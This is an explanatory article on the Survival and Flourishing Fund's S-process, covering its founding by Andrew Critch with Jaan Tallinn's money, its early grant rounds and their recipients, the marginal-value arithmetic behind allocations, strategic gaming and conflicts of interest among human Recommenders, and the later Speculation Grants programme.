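# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process: Andrew Critch's part in its design, the early grant rounds and how it fared

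## The fund's first rounds, 2019–2020, and who announced and designed them

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a philanthropic body, started in 2019, that calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications from organisations working on humanity's long-term future, organises their evaluation and advises a small number of wealthy donors, who decide where their money goes. Most of the money it has helped to direct comes from one donor, Jaan Tallinn. Much of that money supports work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), though grants have also gone to longevity research, charter cities and legal rights for nature. The fund's first two rounds with outside donors came to around $2 million each. For its main round of 2026, SFF expected donors to give $63.64 million.

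SFF forms its advice through the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". In each round it invites several people, called Recommenders, to evaluate the applications. Each Recommender states in numbers how much good additional money would do at each applicant. The Funders, the donors whose money the round distributes, state in a similar way how much they want to rely on each Recommender. A spreadsheet, or in later years purpose-built software, uses both sets of numbers to calculate what each applicant would receive. Funders can therefore try relying on different Recommenders before settling on any grant.

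ABCD's *Keynote Session* (2019), a conference programme, lists Tallinn as a co-founder of Skype and of the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. (Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity could not recover.) Andrew Critch, who set up SFF with Tallinn's support, trained as a mathematician. His homepage, *Andrew Critch*, lists algorithmic trading at Jane Street Capital, two years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and, from 2017, a research post at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Oliver Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI.

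### From BERI to SFF

SFF grew out of an older charity of Critch's, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). In *March 2017* (2017), the Long-Term Future Fund explained a first grant of $14,838 to BERI, which it described as a new non-profit, independent of any university, that would give existential-risk researchers administrative and technical help. BERI later also made grants to other charities from Tallinn's donations.

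In August 2019 BERI announced that it would give up this second role. Griffes (2019) posted the statement on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, under the title *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*. BERI wrote that the work would pass to "one or more other teams and/or processes" separate from BERI. It called Critch "instrumental" in the grants so far and said he would oversee the hand-off and probably keep advising Tallinn independently. BERI kept making grants to individuals within its university collaborations.

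Thirteen days later, habryka (2019) told forum readers about a new fund in *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th*. He wrote that the fund was, "as I understand it", taking over a significant chunk of BERI's grantmaking. He was helping to disburse its first open round, of $1 million to $2 million. By January 2020, SFF had taken over most of BERI's grantmaking, according to habryka (2020) in *Survival and Flourishing grant applications open until March 7th*.

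SFF began with a grant of about $2 million from BERI, which had received the money from Tallinn. SFF holds its funds in a donor-advised fund, an account at a larger charity from which the account holder recommends grants. The early tables list SFF and Tallinn as separate Funders, but Tallinn's donations were the source of both Funders' money.

### Who wrote the notices and who built the process

Forum readers learned of the first two open rounds from Habryka, who posted both notices under his name and offered in each to answer questions. Critch had publicly asked EA Forum readers for information on three potential grantees in December 2018, before SFF existed. But his only posts there from 2019 to 2021 are two pieces on AI research. His first post about SFF dates from December 2022 and concerns Speculation Grants, a faster kind of grant that SFF added later. No announcement of a 2019 or 2020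 round under Critch's name has come to light. The record for those rounds is SFF's own announcements, which are unsigned and use "we". Critch may well have drafted some of them, but there is no evidence of this in the text.

He does appear in another role in one of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019). It lists the Recommenders as Alex Flint, Alex Zhu, Andrew Critch, Eric Rogstad, Oliver Habryka and a sixth who preferred to stay anonymous. The man who established the fund and the man who advertised it therefore both evaluated its applicants.

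The announcement does not credit anyone with designing the S-process, and later claims of credit overlap. SFF's biography of Critch says he "co-developed the S-Process" but does not name anyone else who worked on it. Habryka described his own part more strongly in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, who was starting an incubator for software projects. "I historically built the S-process," he told Chen, adding that he had "collaborated a lot with SFF" in building it. Chen published the conversation as *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. Later in 2026, when Lightcone launched a rival platform, Lightcone Commons, it credited the software behind SFF's rounds to Habryka and his team together with Critch, others, and Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that now runs the rounds.

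These accounts are compatible. Habryka may have meant the spreadsheet and the later software when he spoke of building, while "co-developed" could cover the idea, the rules of the meetings and the tool together. The two men may also remember the proportions differently. Both statements come from interested parties, since one is a biography on the fund's own website and Habryka was explaining to Chen why he wanted to compete with that fund. Still, neither is a claim of sole authorship. The safest description is that Critch and Habryka developed the S-process together, with help from others, and that nobody has set out in detail how much each person contributed.

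### The 2019-Q4 round

SFF's table of past grants starts with six dated to the third quarter of 2019, totalling $880,000 and all from SFF's own account. The first round with a published method, and with Tallinn as a second Funder, came in the fourth quarter. Few applications had arrived three days before the deadline, according to a reminder on the EA Forum, *Survival and Flourishing Fund applications closing in 3 days*, which encouraged more.

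The round ended slightly above the top of its planned range, with $2.01 million going to twenty recipients. SFF listed fourteen grants of its own, totaling $920,000, and fifteen from Tallinn, totaling $1,090,000. The true total could be slightly higher or lower. SFF warned that some listed grants might fall through for practical reasons and that others might be added later. It also left out any grant that a Recommender had vetoed from the official list, even if a Funder paid it.

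The recipients in the table went well beyond AI laboratories. The largest was the Longevity Research Institute, with $300,000 from the two Funders combined. Ought, which did research on using AI to support human reasoning, came second with $250,000, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, came third with $200,000. Smaller grants went to the Charter Cities Institute, the Earth Law Center, a parliamentary group for future generations in Britain, an academic conference on AI ethics, and an organisation called Optimizing Awakening and Kindness, which received $100,000 through a meditation charity. SFF partly explained the variety by saying it had designed the system to favour projects that at least one Recommender was excited to fund over projects that all of them liked.

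The two Funders also distributed their money differently, although it had a common origin. SFF supplied 46 per cent of the round's total, and its share would probably have been close to that at every recipient if the Funders had shared a view of each applicant. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, received $10,000 from SFF and $130,000 from Tallinn, so SFF's share was 7 per cent. CFAR received $150,000 from SFF and $50,000 from Tallinn. Five recipients received money only from SFF and six only from Tallinn, including the Topos Institute, a mathematical research centre to which Tallinn gave $150,000.

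Such gaps could arise in at least two ways. Each Funder was free to give more weight to some Recommenders than to others, so Tallinn may have relied more on somebody who rated ALLFED highly. The Funders could also make final adjustments by hand. SFF published neither the weights nor the figures before adjustment, and it did not identify who set the weights on its own behalf. The table is therefore good evidence that the process let two donors reach different results from the same evaluations, but it does not show how much of the difference the spreadsheet produced.

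Every grant in the round was for general support, so recipients could spend the money as they saw fit instead of on a project agreed in advance. This suited the method, since the Recommenders assigned values to whole applicants at different levels of funding. Chen, an applicant, told Habryka in 2026 that unrestricted grants were one of the things SFF did well.

### Two rounds in 2020

SFF held two rounds in 2020, one in each half of the year, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb joined both as a third Funder. The totals below are sums of the grants SFF listed.

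| Round | Planned | SFF | Tallinn | McCaleb | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | $1–2 million | $920,000 | $1,090,000 | – | $2,010,000 |
| 2020-H1 | $0.8–1.5 million | $650,000 | $920,000 | $250,000 | $1,820,000 |
| 2020-H2 | $2.5–3 million | $650,000 | $2,705,000 | $250,000 | $3,605,000 |

All three rounds gave out more than the top of their estimates. The total nearly doubled from the first half of 2020 to the second, entirely because Tallinn gave more, as SFF and McCaleb each gave exactly the same amount in both. Tallinn's share of the total rose from about half to three quarters. SFF's own listed grants had passed $2 million by the middle of 2020, which was more than the original grant from BERI could cover, so SFF must have found further money.

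In the first half of 2020, LessWrong received the most, a total of $430,000 from the three Funders, followed by MIRI with $340,000. For the second half, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) reports the largest amount for CHAI, $779,000, all of it from Tallinn, followed by $543,000 for MIRI. Those two AI research groups received more than a third of the round's funding. The smaller grants were as varied as before, supporting election science, a blog on the history of progress and a charity called the Center for Applied Utilitarianism. Grants were again for general support, except those to Topos, where Tallinn and McCaleb attached conditions to a combined $295,000.

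Some of these recipients had close ties to the evaluators. Critch had co-founded CFAR and was working at CHAI. Habryka's LessWrong received its grants through CFAR, its legal host. In a field this small, people who know enough to judge the applicants will often have worked with them, and a fund that excluded them all would lose much of its expertise. These ties are hard for an outsider to assess because only two of the six Recommenders in the second round of 2020, Habryka and Rogstad, agreed to be public. Critch may or may not have been among the other four. SFF's announcements described no rules on conflicts of interest, but a former participant, commenting under *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021), recalled "disclosure and conflict of interest policies".

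### What SFF told applicants and readers

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2020) contained only brief criteria. It linked to a page on Tallinn's philanthropy and included one sentence on SFF's own priorities, about supporting organisations that work to improve "humanity's long-term prospects for survival and flourishing". That sentence was broad enough to cover nearly everything on the lists above. The announcement included no statement of priorities for McCaleb, who gave $250,000 in the round. As SFF now describes the process, Recommenders may support applications outside the Funders' priority areas, and sometimes do.

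The firm requirement was that a project be a charity, become one, or find one willing to host it, because SFF could legally pay only charities. University researchers could apply because their universities counted as charities. Some individuals also received funding through universities. In early 2020, for example, Tallinn funded one person's master's degree in mental health, with $30,000 paid through Johns Hopkins University. In January of that year, habryka mentioned "initial plans" for a round open to individuals and smaller projects. By the summer, SFF was directing projects without an institutional home to a sister body, Survival and Flourishing Projects, for smaller grants and service contracts (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2020). Critch's homepage lists him as the director of Survival and Flourishing Projects.

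SFF itself published only the results of its grant rounds. A reader can look up what ALLFED received, and from whom, but the announcements give no reasons for any grant, no scores and no list of the applicants who received nothing. Every Recommender could share their own evaluations, privately or publicly, as long as they protected applicants' privacy and the identity of colleagues who wanted to stay anonymous.

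The method was also hard for outsiders to follow. In its announcement for late 2020, SFF added a couple of sentences to the 2019 description, explaining that Recommenders set a value function for each application and revised it in discussion, and that Funders did the same for each Recommender. It gave no numerical example. When Tallinn set out his giving policies and a commitment for 2020–2024 in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, a commenter asked for a worked example of the S-process. In 2021 another forum reader wanted code or pseudocode to try something similar. The former participant who replied knew of no proper write-up and offered a rough summary from memory.

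## How the S-process turns judgements into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was still running its rounds on a spreadsheet in the first half of 2020, according to its *SFF-2020-H1 S-process recommendations announcement*. By the second half of 2021 it had an app, which its *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) described as unfinished. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who was new to the process, was one of the six Recommenders in that round. He helped allocate $9.6 million and then published a long account of how it was done. Critch has since explained the S-process in a few YouTube videos and SFF has released a demo app, but Habryka told Chen in 2026 that the fund's marketing was still hard to understand.

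### A round from start to finish

Tallinn, sometimes with input from the other Funders, asked people he thought would make good Recommenders whether they wanted to take part. He chose the final group partly at random and partly by rules of thumb, such as having a variety of perspectives and a mix of new and returning members.

The Recommenders looked through the list of applications and declared their conflicts of interest. At the first meeting they voted on those conflicts and said which applicants they wanted to investigate. They also discussed the goal of long-term survival and flourishing, as the Funders, mainly Tallinn, would understand it. The call for applications, *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, had warned that Recommenders did not have to consider late entries.

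Everyone then made a first pass through the list, estimating how much good each applicant would do with various amounts of money. After that they read further, spoke to some applicants and revised their estimates. Usually only one person investigated an applicant, and they didn't spend many hours on it. Mowshowitz thought that some grants of six or seven figures were based on remarkably little investigation.

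The Recommenders held discussions in the second meeting, an optional extra meeting and the third meeting. The app showed where their figures differed most, and the group chose what to discuss by approval voting (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023), in which each person can support as many topics as they like. The figures became final late in the third meeting.

The Funders could read the Recommenders' notes and watch recordings of the discussions before deciding how much to rely on each Recommender. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a Recommender in the 2026 round described the basic idea as a competition to convince the Funders. In late 2021, the Recommender with the most money to direct had about twice as much as the one with the least, or three times as much counting money held for later rounds. Recommenders didn't know their shares in advance, so they had to enter figures that would make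 sense for either a large or a small budget.

The app then calculated the grants. Funders could still adjust the amounts by hand and make other grants based on what they had learned.

### The curves and the $1,000 turns

A Recommender's figures for an applicant form a marginal value function, a curve that gives the value of the next dollar once the applicant has already received some amount x. In 2021 the app offered three settings for it:

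- the value of the first dollar, v0
- the last useful dollar, m, after which more money does no good
- the curvature of the line between those two points.

With no curvature the function is a straight line:

v(x) = v0(1 − x/m)

If v0 is 10 and m is $200,000, the first dollar has a value of 10, the dollar after $100,000 has a value of 5, and money beyond $200,000 has no value.

Recommenders also set a curve for Hold, a virtual applicant that stands for keeping the money for a later round. Without Hold, a Recommender would have to spend everything, even on applicants worse than those likely to turn up next year.

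The software distributes the money $1,000 at a time, taking each step from one Recommender's budget and giving it to whatever that Recommender values most at that point. The recipient now has more money, so its next dollar is worth less on everyone's curves. The Recommenders take turns until their budgets run out. The Funders' curves divide money among the Recommenders in the same way, with each $1,000 going to the Recommender whom the Funder most wants to rely on next. A Funder with $200,000 and identical curves for two Recommenders would give them $100,000 each.

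In a hypothetical example, recommenders A and B have $100,000 each, and neither assigns any value to anything on the other's list.

| Recommender | Option | First dollar (v0) | Last useful dollar (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 10 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| A | Y | 5 | $100,000 | $0 |
| B | Z | 8 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| B | Hold | 4, constant | none | $50,000 |

A's money goes to X until the next dollar there is worth no more than the first dollar to Y. That happens when 10(1 − x/$200,000) = 5, which gives x = $100,000, A's whole budget. B's money goes to Z until the value of the next dollar there falls to 4, the value of Hold. That happens at $50,000, and the Funder keeps the other $50,000.

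Only comparisons within one person's figures matter here. If B doubled every figure they gave, the result would be the same. B's 8 for Z and A's 5 for Y don't show that B likes Z more than A likes Y, because the two people have no common unit.

### Why the Funder moves last

Since the curves continue beyond the money available, the software can also show what a larger budget would fund. Suppose the Funder in the example is considering adding $30,000. Through A, X would get $15,000 more and Y would get its first $15,000, leaving both with a marginal value of 4.25. Through B, all of it would go to Hold, so the Funder would gain nothing by adding it.

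Habryka gave Chen a larger-scale example of the same comparison. At the end of a round, a Funder can move a slider to see which grants would follow from giving nothing, $1 million, $2 million or $3 million. A Funder who had planned to give $2 million but finds the Recommenders' reasoning poor can give $200,000 instead, or leave. Habryka contrasted this with a foundation, where a donor has to put up an endowment and hire permanent staff before seeing any grants.

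This is probably the most attractive feature of the S-process for a donor with little time. It reduces the trust a donor needs at the start, but the simulation only shows where the money would go. To find out whether those grants are good, the Funder still has to read the notes or trust somebody who has.

### Does one enthusiast suffice?

The example supports SFF's claim to favour what one Recommender is excited to fund, at least in how the process handles dissent. If a third Recommender, C, joined and concluded that Z is harmful, the lowest useful entry would be zero. That would keep C's money away from Z without affecting B's, so Z would still get $50,000. If C could enter −8 and the software averaged everyone's figures, Z's first dollar would score (0 + 8 − 8)/3 = 0 and Z would get nothing.

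The word "excited" is less accurate. If B valued Z's first dollar at only 5, barely above Hold, Z would still get $20,000. In the original example, Y gets nothing even though A thinks it worth funding, because A has a better use for all the money. An applicant needs a supporter who still has money left after funding higher priorities, and if that supporter's budget is large, their support can be lukewarm.

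Mowshowitz saw this happen in late 2021, when the six Recommenders together nearly managed to spend all of the $9.6 million available. Any one of them, given the whole sum, would have returned a substantial part of it for lack of good places to put it. He thought that an applicant in that round benefited from having a very enthusiastic Recommender, but mostly needed only to persuade one that a grant was better than doing nothing. Enthusiasm would matter more if there were less money or more good applicants.

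Habryka told Chen that the process includes a "mean recommender" that averages everyone's valuations, and that Funders who want the average view can assign money to it as they would to a person.

### The reward for asking for more

Mowshowitz's advice to applicants included asking for lots of money and having a credible story about how they would spend it. The arithmetic supports this advice. If Z persuades B that it could use $200,000 instead of $100,000, B values Z's first dollar the same as before, but the value of each further dollar falls half as fast. That value now reaches 4 at $100,000, so Z's grant doubles and Hold gets nothing.

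In general, if t is the value of a Recommender's best alternative, a straight-line curve leads to a grant of m(1 − t/v0), as long as the budget lasts. The grant is proportional to m, the claimed capacity. Doubling m raises the grant by more than doubling v0, the first-dollar value, does whenever v0 is more than 1.5 times t. If B doubled Z's first-dollar value to 16 and left m at $100,000, Z would get $75,000.

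This is fine if Z really can make good use of $200,000, but the estimate of m comes largely from the applicant. Mowshowitz gave the example of a charity that has good uses for $200,000 and no plans beyond that. A Recommender who enters $200,000 as the point where more money stops being useful will give the charity less than it needs. If the charity adds that more money would spare it from fundraising next year, the Recommender can enter $400,000, and the charity will probably get its $200,000 and perhaps a good deal more.

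Recommenders could correct for this with the curvature setting, which can keep the value high until just before m and then let it drop. They tried to adjust, but Mowshowitz thought they didn't do nearly enough. He also worried that charities that save their grant money tend to find it harder to raise more. The group told a few recipients not to feel obliged to spend their grants soon.

### What a curve cannot express

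The three settings also caused trouble for Recommenders who had no wish to favour anyone. An applicant may have an excellent use for its first $100,000 and only a passable use for the next $100,000. Its curve should stay high, drop, and then continue at a lower level, but the settings could only produce a single smooth bend. The developers planned to let Recommenders enter any curve that never rises, which would help with the shape but would not clarify what the numbers mean.

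Mowshowitz thought that honest estimates of impact would differ between applicants by factors of ten or a hundred, but nobody in his round entered figures that far apart. The Recommenders more or less ranked the applicants and spread their figures over a modest range. If A valued X's first dollar at a hundred times Y's, X would have to receive $198,000 of its $200,000 before Y got anything. With values of 10 and 5, Y would start receiving money once X had received $100,000. A modest range therefore spreads money more widely than the Recommenders' own beliefs might justify, although it also limits the damage when one of those beliefs is badly wrong.

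A Recommender could work backwards by choosing a grant and then adjusting the curve until the software produced it. Mowshowitz regarded this as rather dishonest for anyone who took the inputs seriously. He also saw the point of restricting Recommenders to smooth, falling curves, which correct some large biases in people's instincts about money.

Hold was hard to value, because Recommenders had to estimate the worth of money that somebody else would allocate later. They also had to weigh their own judgement against what Tallinn and the other Funders would want. Five years later, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), still thought that a single marginal value had to reflect too many conflicting considerations. He saw no way to fix this without making the process even more complicated.

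### Letting somebody else pay

Suppose two Recommenders have $100,000 each, and both want most to give W the $100,000 it needs. If both report this honestly, they take turns funding W until each has paid $50,000, which leaves each with $50,000 for a second choice. If one of them enters zero for W instead, the other pays the full $100,000. W still gets its money, but the Recommender who entered zero has $100,000 left for a second choice, while the honest one has nothing.

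Something similar happens without any intent to deceive. If W is one person's first choice and another's third, the first person will have paid for much of it before the other reaches it. Mowshowitz found that this often decided whose remaining priorities got funded. Near the end of the round, the Recommenders could see the likely grants on screen and work out how changing their figures would alter those grants. He was most tempted to change his own when somebody else was about to fund a project he considered harmful.

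The main protection against this kind of gaming was that people chose not to do it. Mowshowitz decided to trust the process and believed that the others did too. Recommenders also had practical reasons to refrain, because Funders could give less money to a Recommender who behaved badly and SFF could decline to invite that person back. Habryka told Chen that checking for gaming is one reason the Funder should move last. Mowshowitz added in a 2026 post that nobody can game the system much without being obvious, and that SFF shuts out people who try.

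That is encouraging from someone who has been through four rounds, but a low figure entered for strategic reasons looks the same as one entered in good faith. Funders can only tell them apart from the notes and discussions, for instance when a Recommender praises W at length and then offers it nothing, and a Recommender who was careful to hide the strategy would also say little in the meetings.

Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, describes a different rule for his new platform. People who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets, up to the amount they agree on. Who pays for W then no longer depends on who reaches it first, but people can still gain by hiding their interest in W, because the platform can only split the cost among those who admit to wanting the project.

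### The unilateralist's curse and the lost veto

When any member of a group can act alone, the member with the most optimistic view of an action tends to decide for everyone. The rule that lets one enthusiast fund a strange but excellent project also creates this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse. Mowshowitz thought the S-process took it to an extreme, because the calculation barely distinguishes between a Recommender who finds a project unimpressive and one who finds it terrible.

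Discussion influenced the grants in ways that the numbers could not. Several applicants had supporters at first but struck other Recommenders as harmful, and many of these applicants ended up with nothing. In extreme cases, the group could also use what Mowshowitz called an ultimatum. He believed somebody would have used it if one particular organisation had been about to get money, but he was not sure it would have worked.

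The 2019 rules had included a weaker tool, a veto that kept a grant off the official list but didn't stop a Funder from paying it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to show all grants from its own account on its homepage, even if vetoed, but made no such promise for Tallinn's grants.

The veto still existed when the late 2021 round began, and it put its holders in an awkward position, because anyone who did not veto a grant would seem to have approved it. Mowshowitz would have felt obliged to veto one organisation, and two more if they had been selected for grants. The organisations would still have received the money, but the public would have known less about where it went. Others in the group made similar points, and all six agreed to give up the veto.

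SFF later gave dissenting Recommenders a way to object openly. By the first half of 2022, its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* identified controversial grants that some Recommenders wanted to disown publicly. In 2023, SFF described the notation as one asterisk for each such Recommender, though nobody requested one in that round. Neither the asterisk nor the veto reduces the applicant's funding, but the asterisk is better because it shows readers the disagreement, while the veto concealed the grant itself.

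### Mowshowitz's proposed repairs

Mowshowitz suggested letting Recommenders enter negative values, which the others would see clearly and each decide how to respond to. He wanted Recommenders to distinguish between changing a figure because they had learned something about the applicant and changing it to defer to a colleague whose conclusion they did not share.

In the example, C could enter −8 for Z. B would notice, ask why and perhaps reduce the 8. This warning seems useful and seems to take little effort, especially when there are too many applicants to discuss them all. Having the software subtract C's figure from B's would be much riskier, because their numbers have no common unit and C could block Z by entering −800. Mowshowitz had looked for mathematical solutions and concluded that all of them created terrible strategic incentives.

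He also proposed paying for consensus choices first. If most Recommenders would fund an organisation when distributing all the money alone, it would receive its grant before the software divided the rest among them. This would remove much of the temptation to let others pay. If five of six Recommenders wanted W and a majority was enough, one of them could hide that preference, but W would still get its grant from the common pot and that Recommender would save nothing. Hiding a preference would benefit only a Recommender whose support decided whether there was a majority.

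Funding the consensus first would leave less money for projects with a single champion, which SFF says it wants to favour. Funders would also have less control, because part of their money would go out before their choice of Recommenders counted. A majority can also share a blind spot. Mowshowitz himself complained that most of the money in the round had gone to organisations with explicit effective altruist branding, partly because most of his colleagues thought in that movement's terms. This approach could well have strengthened that tendency.

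SFF does not appear to have adopted either idea. According to Mowshowitz in 2026, the core of the process had stayed the same since his first round, apart from a new preliminary evaluation of applications.

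## Larger rounds, fast grants and separate tracks, 2021–2025

SFF organised about $5 million of giving in 2020 and about four times as much in 2021. Its homepage listed a total for each year, and Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* has a copy from February 2026. The seven totals add up to about $152 million. SFF didn't explain what the totals included, so the table compares them with sums of the rounds and grants it announced, in millions of dollars.

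| Year | SFF's total | Rounds and grants SFF announced |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 0.9 in the third quarter; 0.9 from SFF's own account and 1.1 from Tallinn in the fourth |
| 2020 | 5 | 1.8 and 3.6 |
| 2021 | 20 | 9.8 and 9.6 |
| 2022 | 16 | 8.7 and 9.5 |
| 2023 | 33 | 20.1 and 21.3, including 9.6 from Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | 41 | 19.9 (main round), 4.1 (hardware round), 16.6 (Initiative Committee) |
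| 2025 | 35 | 34.9 |

The 2019 total seems to leave out Tallinn's fourth-quarter grants, which are also missing from the list of past grants on SFF's homepage. Grants from SFF's own account came to $1.8 million over the two quarters. For 2022, the grants SFF lists add up to about $2 million more than its stated total, perhaps because some of them fell through.

The 2023 total adds up only if it excludes Lightspeed Grants, a programme that Habryka's Lightcone ran alongside SFF's second round that year. Lightspeed had its own Recommenders, but Tallinn was again the largest Funder. It settled its amounts first, and SFF's Recommenders took them into account to avoid overfunding anyone who had applied to both. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million, slightly more than the $9.16 million from SFF's own Recommenders. Many Lightspeed grants were for projects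 run by one person, and a few were as small as $1,000. In the same period, Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at MIT on his own initiative. SFF's Recommenders later judged that $223,000 was the right amount, but the grant stayed at $1 million.

The 2024 total includes $16.6 million that did not go through the S-process. It came from the Initiative Committee, in which Tallinn, SFF's advisers and a few anonymous voters choose grants without taking applications. The largest grant, $4 million, went to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. A further $4.1 million came from a special round on hardware that could enforce limits on how people use AI chips. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) puts his own grants for that year at $51 million, so roughly three quarters of his giving went through SFF.

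The total fell from $41 million to $35 million in 2025, but SFF has listed no Initiative Committee grants for that year. S-process grants alone rose from $24 million to $35 million. However, $9.7 million of the 2025 figure was in Matching Pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for instance, chose a rate of 25 cents per outside dollar, so it would have to raise about $2.8 million to collect its full $696,000. Applicants who accepted such terms got a boost in the calculation. Tallinn wanted them to fundraise more widely because SFF's money was "getting ridiculously contested".

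### The two rounds of 2021

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) names four of the six Recommenders in the first round of 2021: Ben Hoskin, Katja Grace, Habryka and Adam Marblestone. SFF no longer gave from its own account, and Tallinn supplied $9.5 million and McCaleb $243,000. CFAR received the most, $1,207,000, followed by LessWrong with $1,055,000 and Alpenglow, a British policy group now called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, with $1,013,000.

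In the second round, Habryka, Mowshowitz and Beth Barnes agreed to be named publicly. A new Funder, the Casey and Family Foundation, joined Tallinn and McCaleb and gave its whole $500,000 to Lightcone. The largest recipients were the Long-Term Future Fund ($1,417,000), which itself makes grants, the Center on Long-Term Risk ($1,218,000) and ALLFED ($979,000).

Mowshowitz's complaint that most of the $9.6 million went to organisations with explicit effective altruist branding is broadly right. Grants paid through the Centre for Effective Altruism or the Effective Altruism Foundation made up almost exactly half of the money the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed. Including Lightcone, as Mowshowitz did, raises the share to 59 per cent.

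He attributed the surplus of money over good applications mainly to the wealth of early cryptocurrency investors. Recommenders had so little time for each applicant that they relied on their existing impressions and on earlier funders' decisions. This gave an advantage to organisations that insiders knew and trusted.

ALLFED was one applicant that got a close look. It had averaged a range of estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war and applied the average to future years. The objection was that every year without a war is evidence for the lower estimates, so the figure should fall over time. The Recommenders were most bothered that ALLFED had heard this objection and not corrected its estimate. Mowshowitz and others redid the calculation and found the work still looked very worthwhile. ALLFED got a large grant, but Mowshowitz thought it would otherwise have been substantially larger. ALLFED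 first defended its method and later revised its model.

### Grants to people close to the process

Recommenders had to recuse themselves from directing money to applicants they were too close to. Mowshowitz recused himself from Lightcone and the Median Foundation. He wasn't sure the Lightcone recusal was necessary and believed it cost Lightcone a decent amount of money. One supporter can be enough to secure a grant, so it matters a great deal if the person who knows the applicant best has to step aside.

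The rule does not prevent grants to a Recommender's own organisation, since the others can still fund it. The grant lists contain several.

| Round | Recipient | Connection | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-H1 | LessWrong | Habryka, a Recommender | $1,055,000 |
| 2021-H1 | Critch's research at CHAI | Critch, who set up SFF | $898,000 |
| 2021-H1 | AI Impacts | Grace, a Recommender | $303,000 |
| 2021-H2 | Lightcone | Habryka, a Recommender | $880,000 |
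| 2024 | Balsa Policy Institute | Mowshowitz, a Recommender | $33,000 |
| 2025 | MIRI | Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, Recommenders | $1,607,000 |

The three grants from the first half of 2021 made up 23 per cent of that round. CFAR, the round's largest recipient, was another organisation Critch had co-founded. SFF did not name him as a Recommender, but two of the six were anonymous. Lightcone, including LessWrong, was awarded about $8.8 million between 2021 and 2025, of which $1.9 million came from the Initiative Committee. That committee also gave Mowshowitz an unconditional $200,000 in 2024, which may bear on his accounts of the fund, though these are often critical.

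SFF doesn't publish who recused themselves from which decisions, so outsiders can see the connections but can't check how the rule worked. Lightcone kept winning support as the panels' membership changed, so simple self-dealing is an unlikely explanation. But Tallinn chose the panels, largely from a small circle of people who knew one another.

### Speculation Grants

A round takes six to eight months from announcement to results. In 2022 SFF added a faster route, Speculation Grants, and it credits Critch and Habryka with designing both the process and the software. According to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, about 20 volunteers, called Speculators, started with a combined budget of about $4 million. Tallinn supplied the money, and each Speculator could approve grants alone, in principle within a week of the request.

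The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was one of them, and he invited readers of his blog to pitch charities for his $200,000, saying that a single paragraph would do (Aaronson, 2022). The early grants included $150,000 for the Language Model Safety Fund, $30,000 for a children's mathematics circle in Oregon and $20,000 for the Cave Exploration Society. SFF warned that such grants reflected individual decisions and might not match its own long-term vision.

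Critch described the programme on the EA Forum in December 2022, in *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed the month before, leaving many charities without money they had expected. Tallinn had responded by doubling the Speculators' budgets, which then totalled about $10 million. By February 2025 there were about 40 Speculators with a combined $20 million, according to the fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*.

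Recipients still have to submit a full application for the next main round. If that round recommends more than they have already received, they get the difference. They never have to give anything back.

The same round decides what happens to the Speculator's budget. SFF records an "impact future" for each grant and settles it in three steps:

1. The Recommenders' curves give the grant a value, f, measured against the most valuable dollar Tallinn gives in the round. That dollar counts as $1, so f cannot exceed the size of the grant.
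2. Tallinn chooses a total amount, B, for topping up all the Speculators' budgets.
3. Each Speculator gets back f × B / F, where F is the sum of f over all the grants.

In SFF's example, Alice has $200,000 and grants $50,000 to the Beta Institute. Based on the Recommenders' curves, that grant is worth $33,000. Tallinn sets B at three times F, so Alice gets back three times that value, or $99,000. She then has $249,000 to give away ($200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000). If she is also a Recommender, SFF removes her figures before calculating the grant's value.

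If a second Speculator, Bob, makes a $50,000 grant that comes out at only $17,000, and his and Alice's are the only two grants, F is $50,000. If B is $150,000, Bob gets back $51,000, so he recovers what he spent even though he chose worse than Alice. If B is $100,000, the amount the two of them spent, Alice gets back $66,000 and Bob $34,000. Their total budget stays the same, but $16,000 moves from Bob to Alice. B therefore determines both how fast the programme grows and how good a grant must be for its Speculator to recover the money.

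The settlement depends on what a panel thinks at the next round, whether or not results are in by then. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not generally track what grantees do afterwards. A Speculator who wants a larger budget therefore has a reason to fund what the next Recommenders will like.

### A formula without negative values

A commenter on Critch's post warned that if a harmful grant can settle no lower than zero, a Speculator might profit from funding a project that will probably do harm but has a small chance of looking spectacular. The temptation would be strongest when every other Speculator had refused to fund it.

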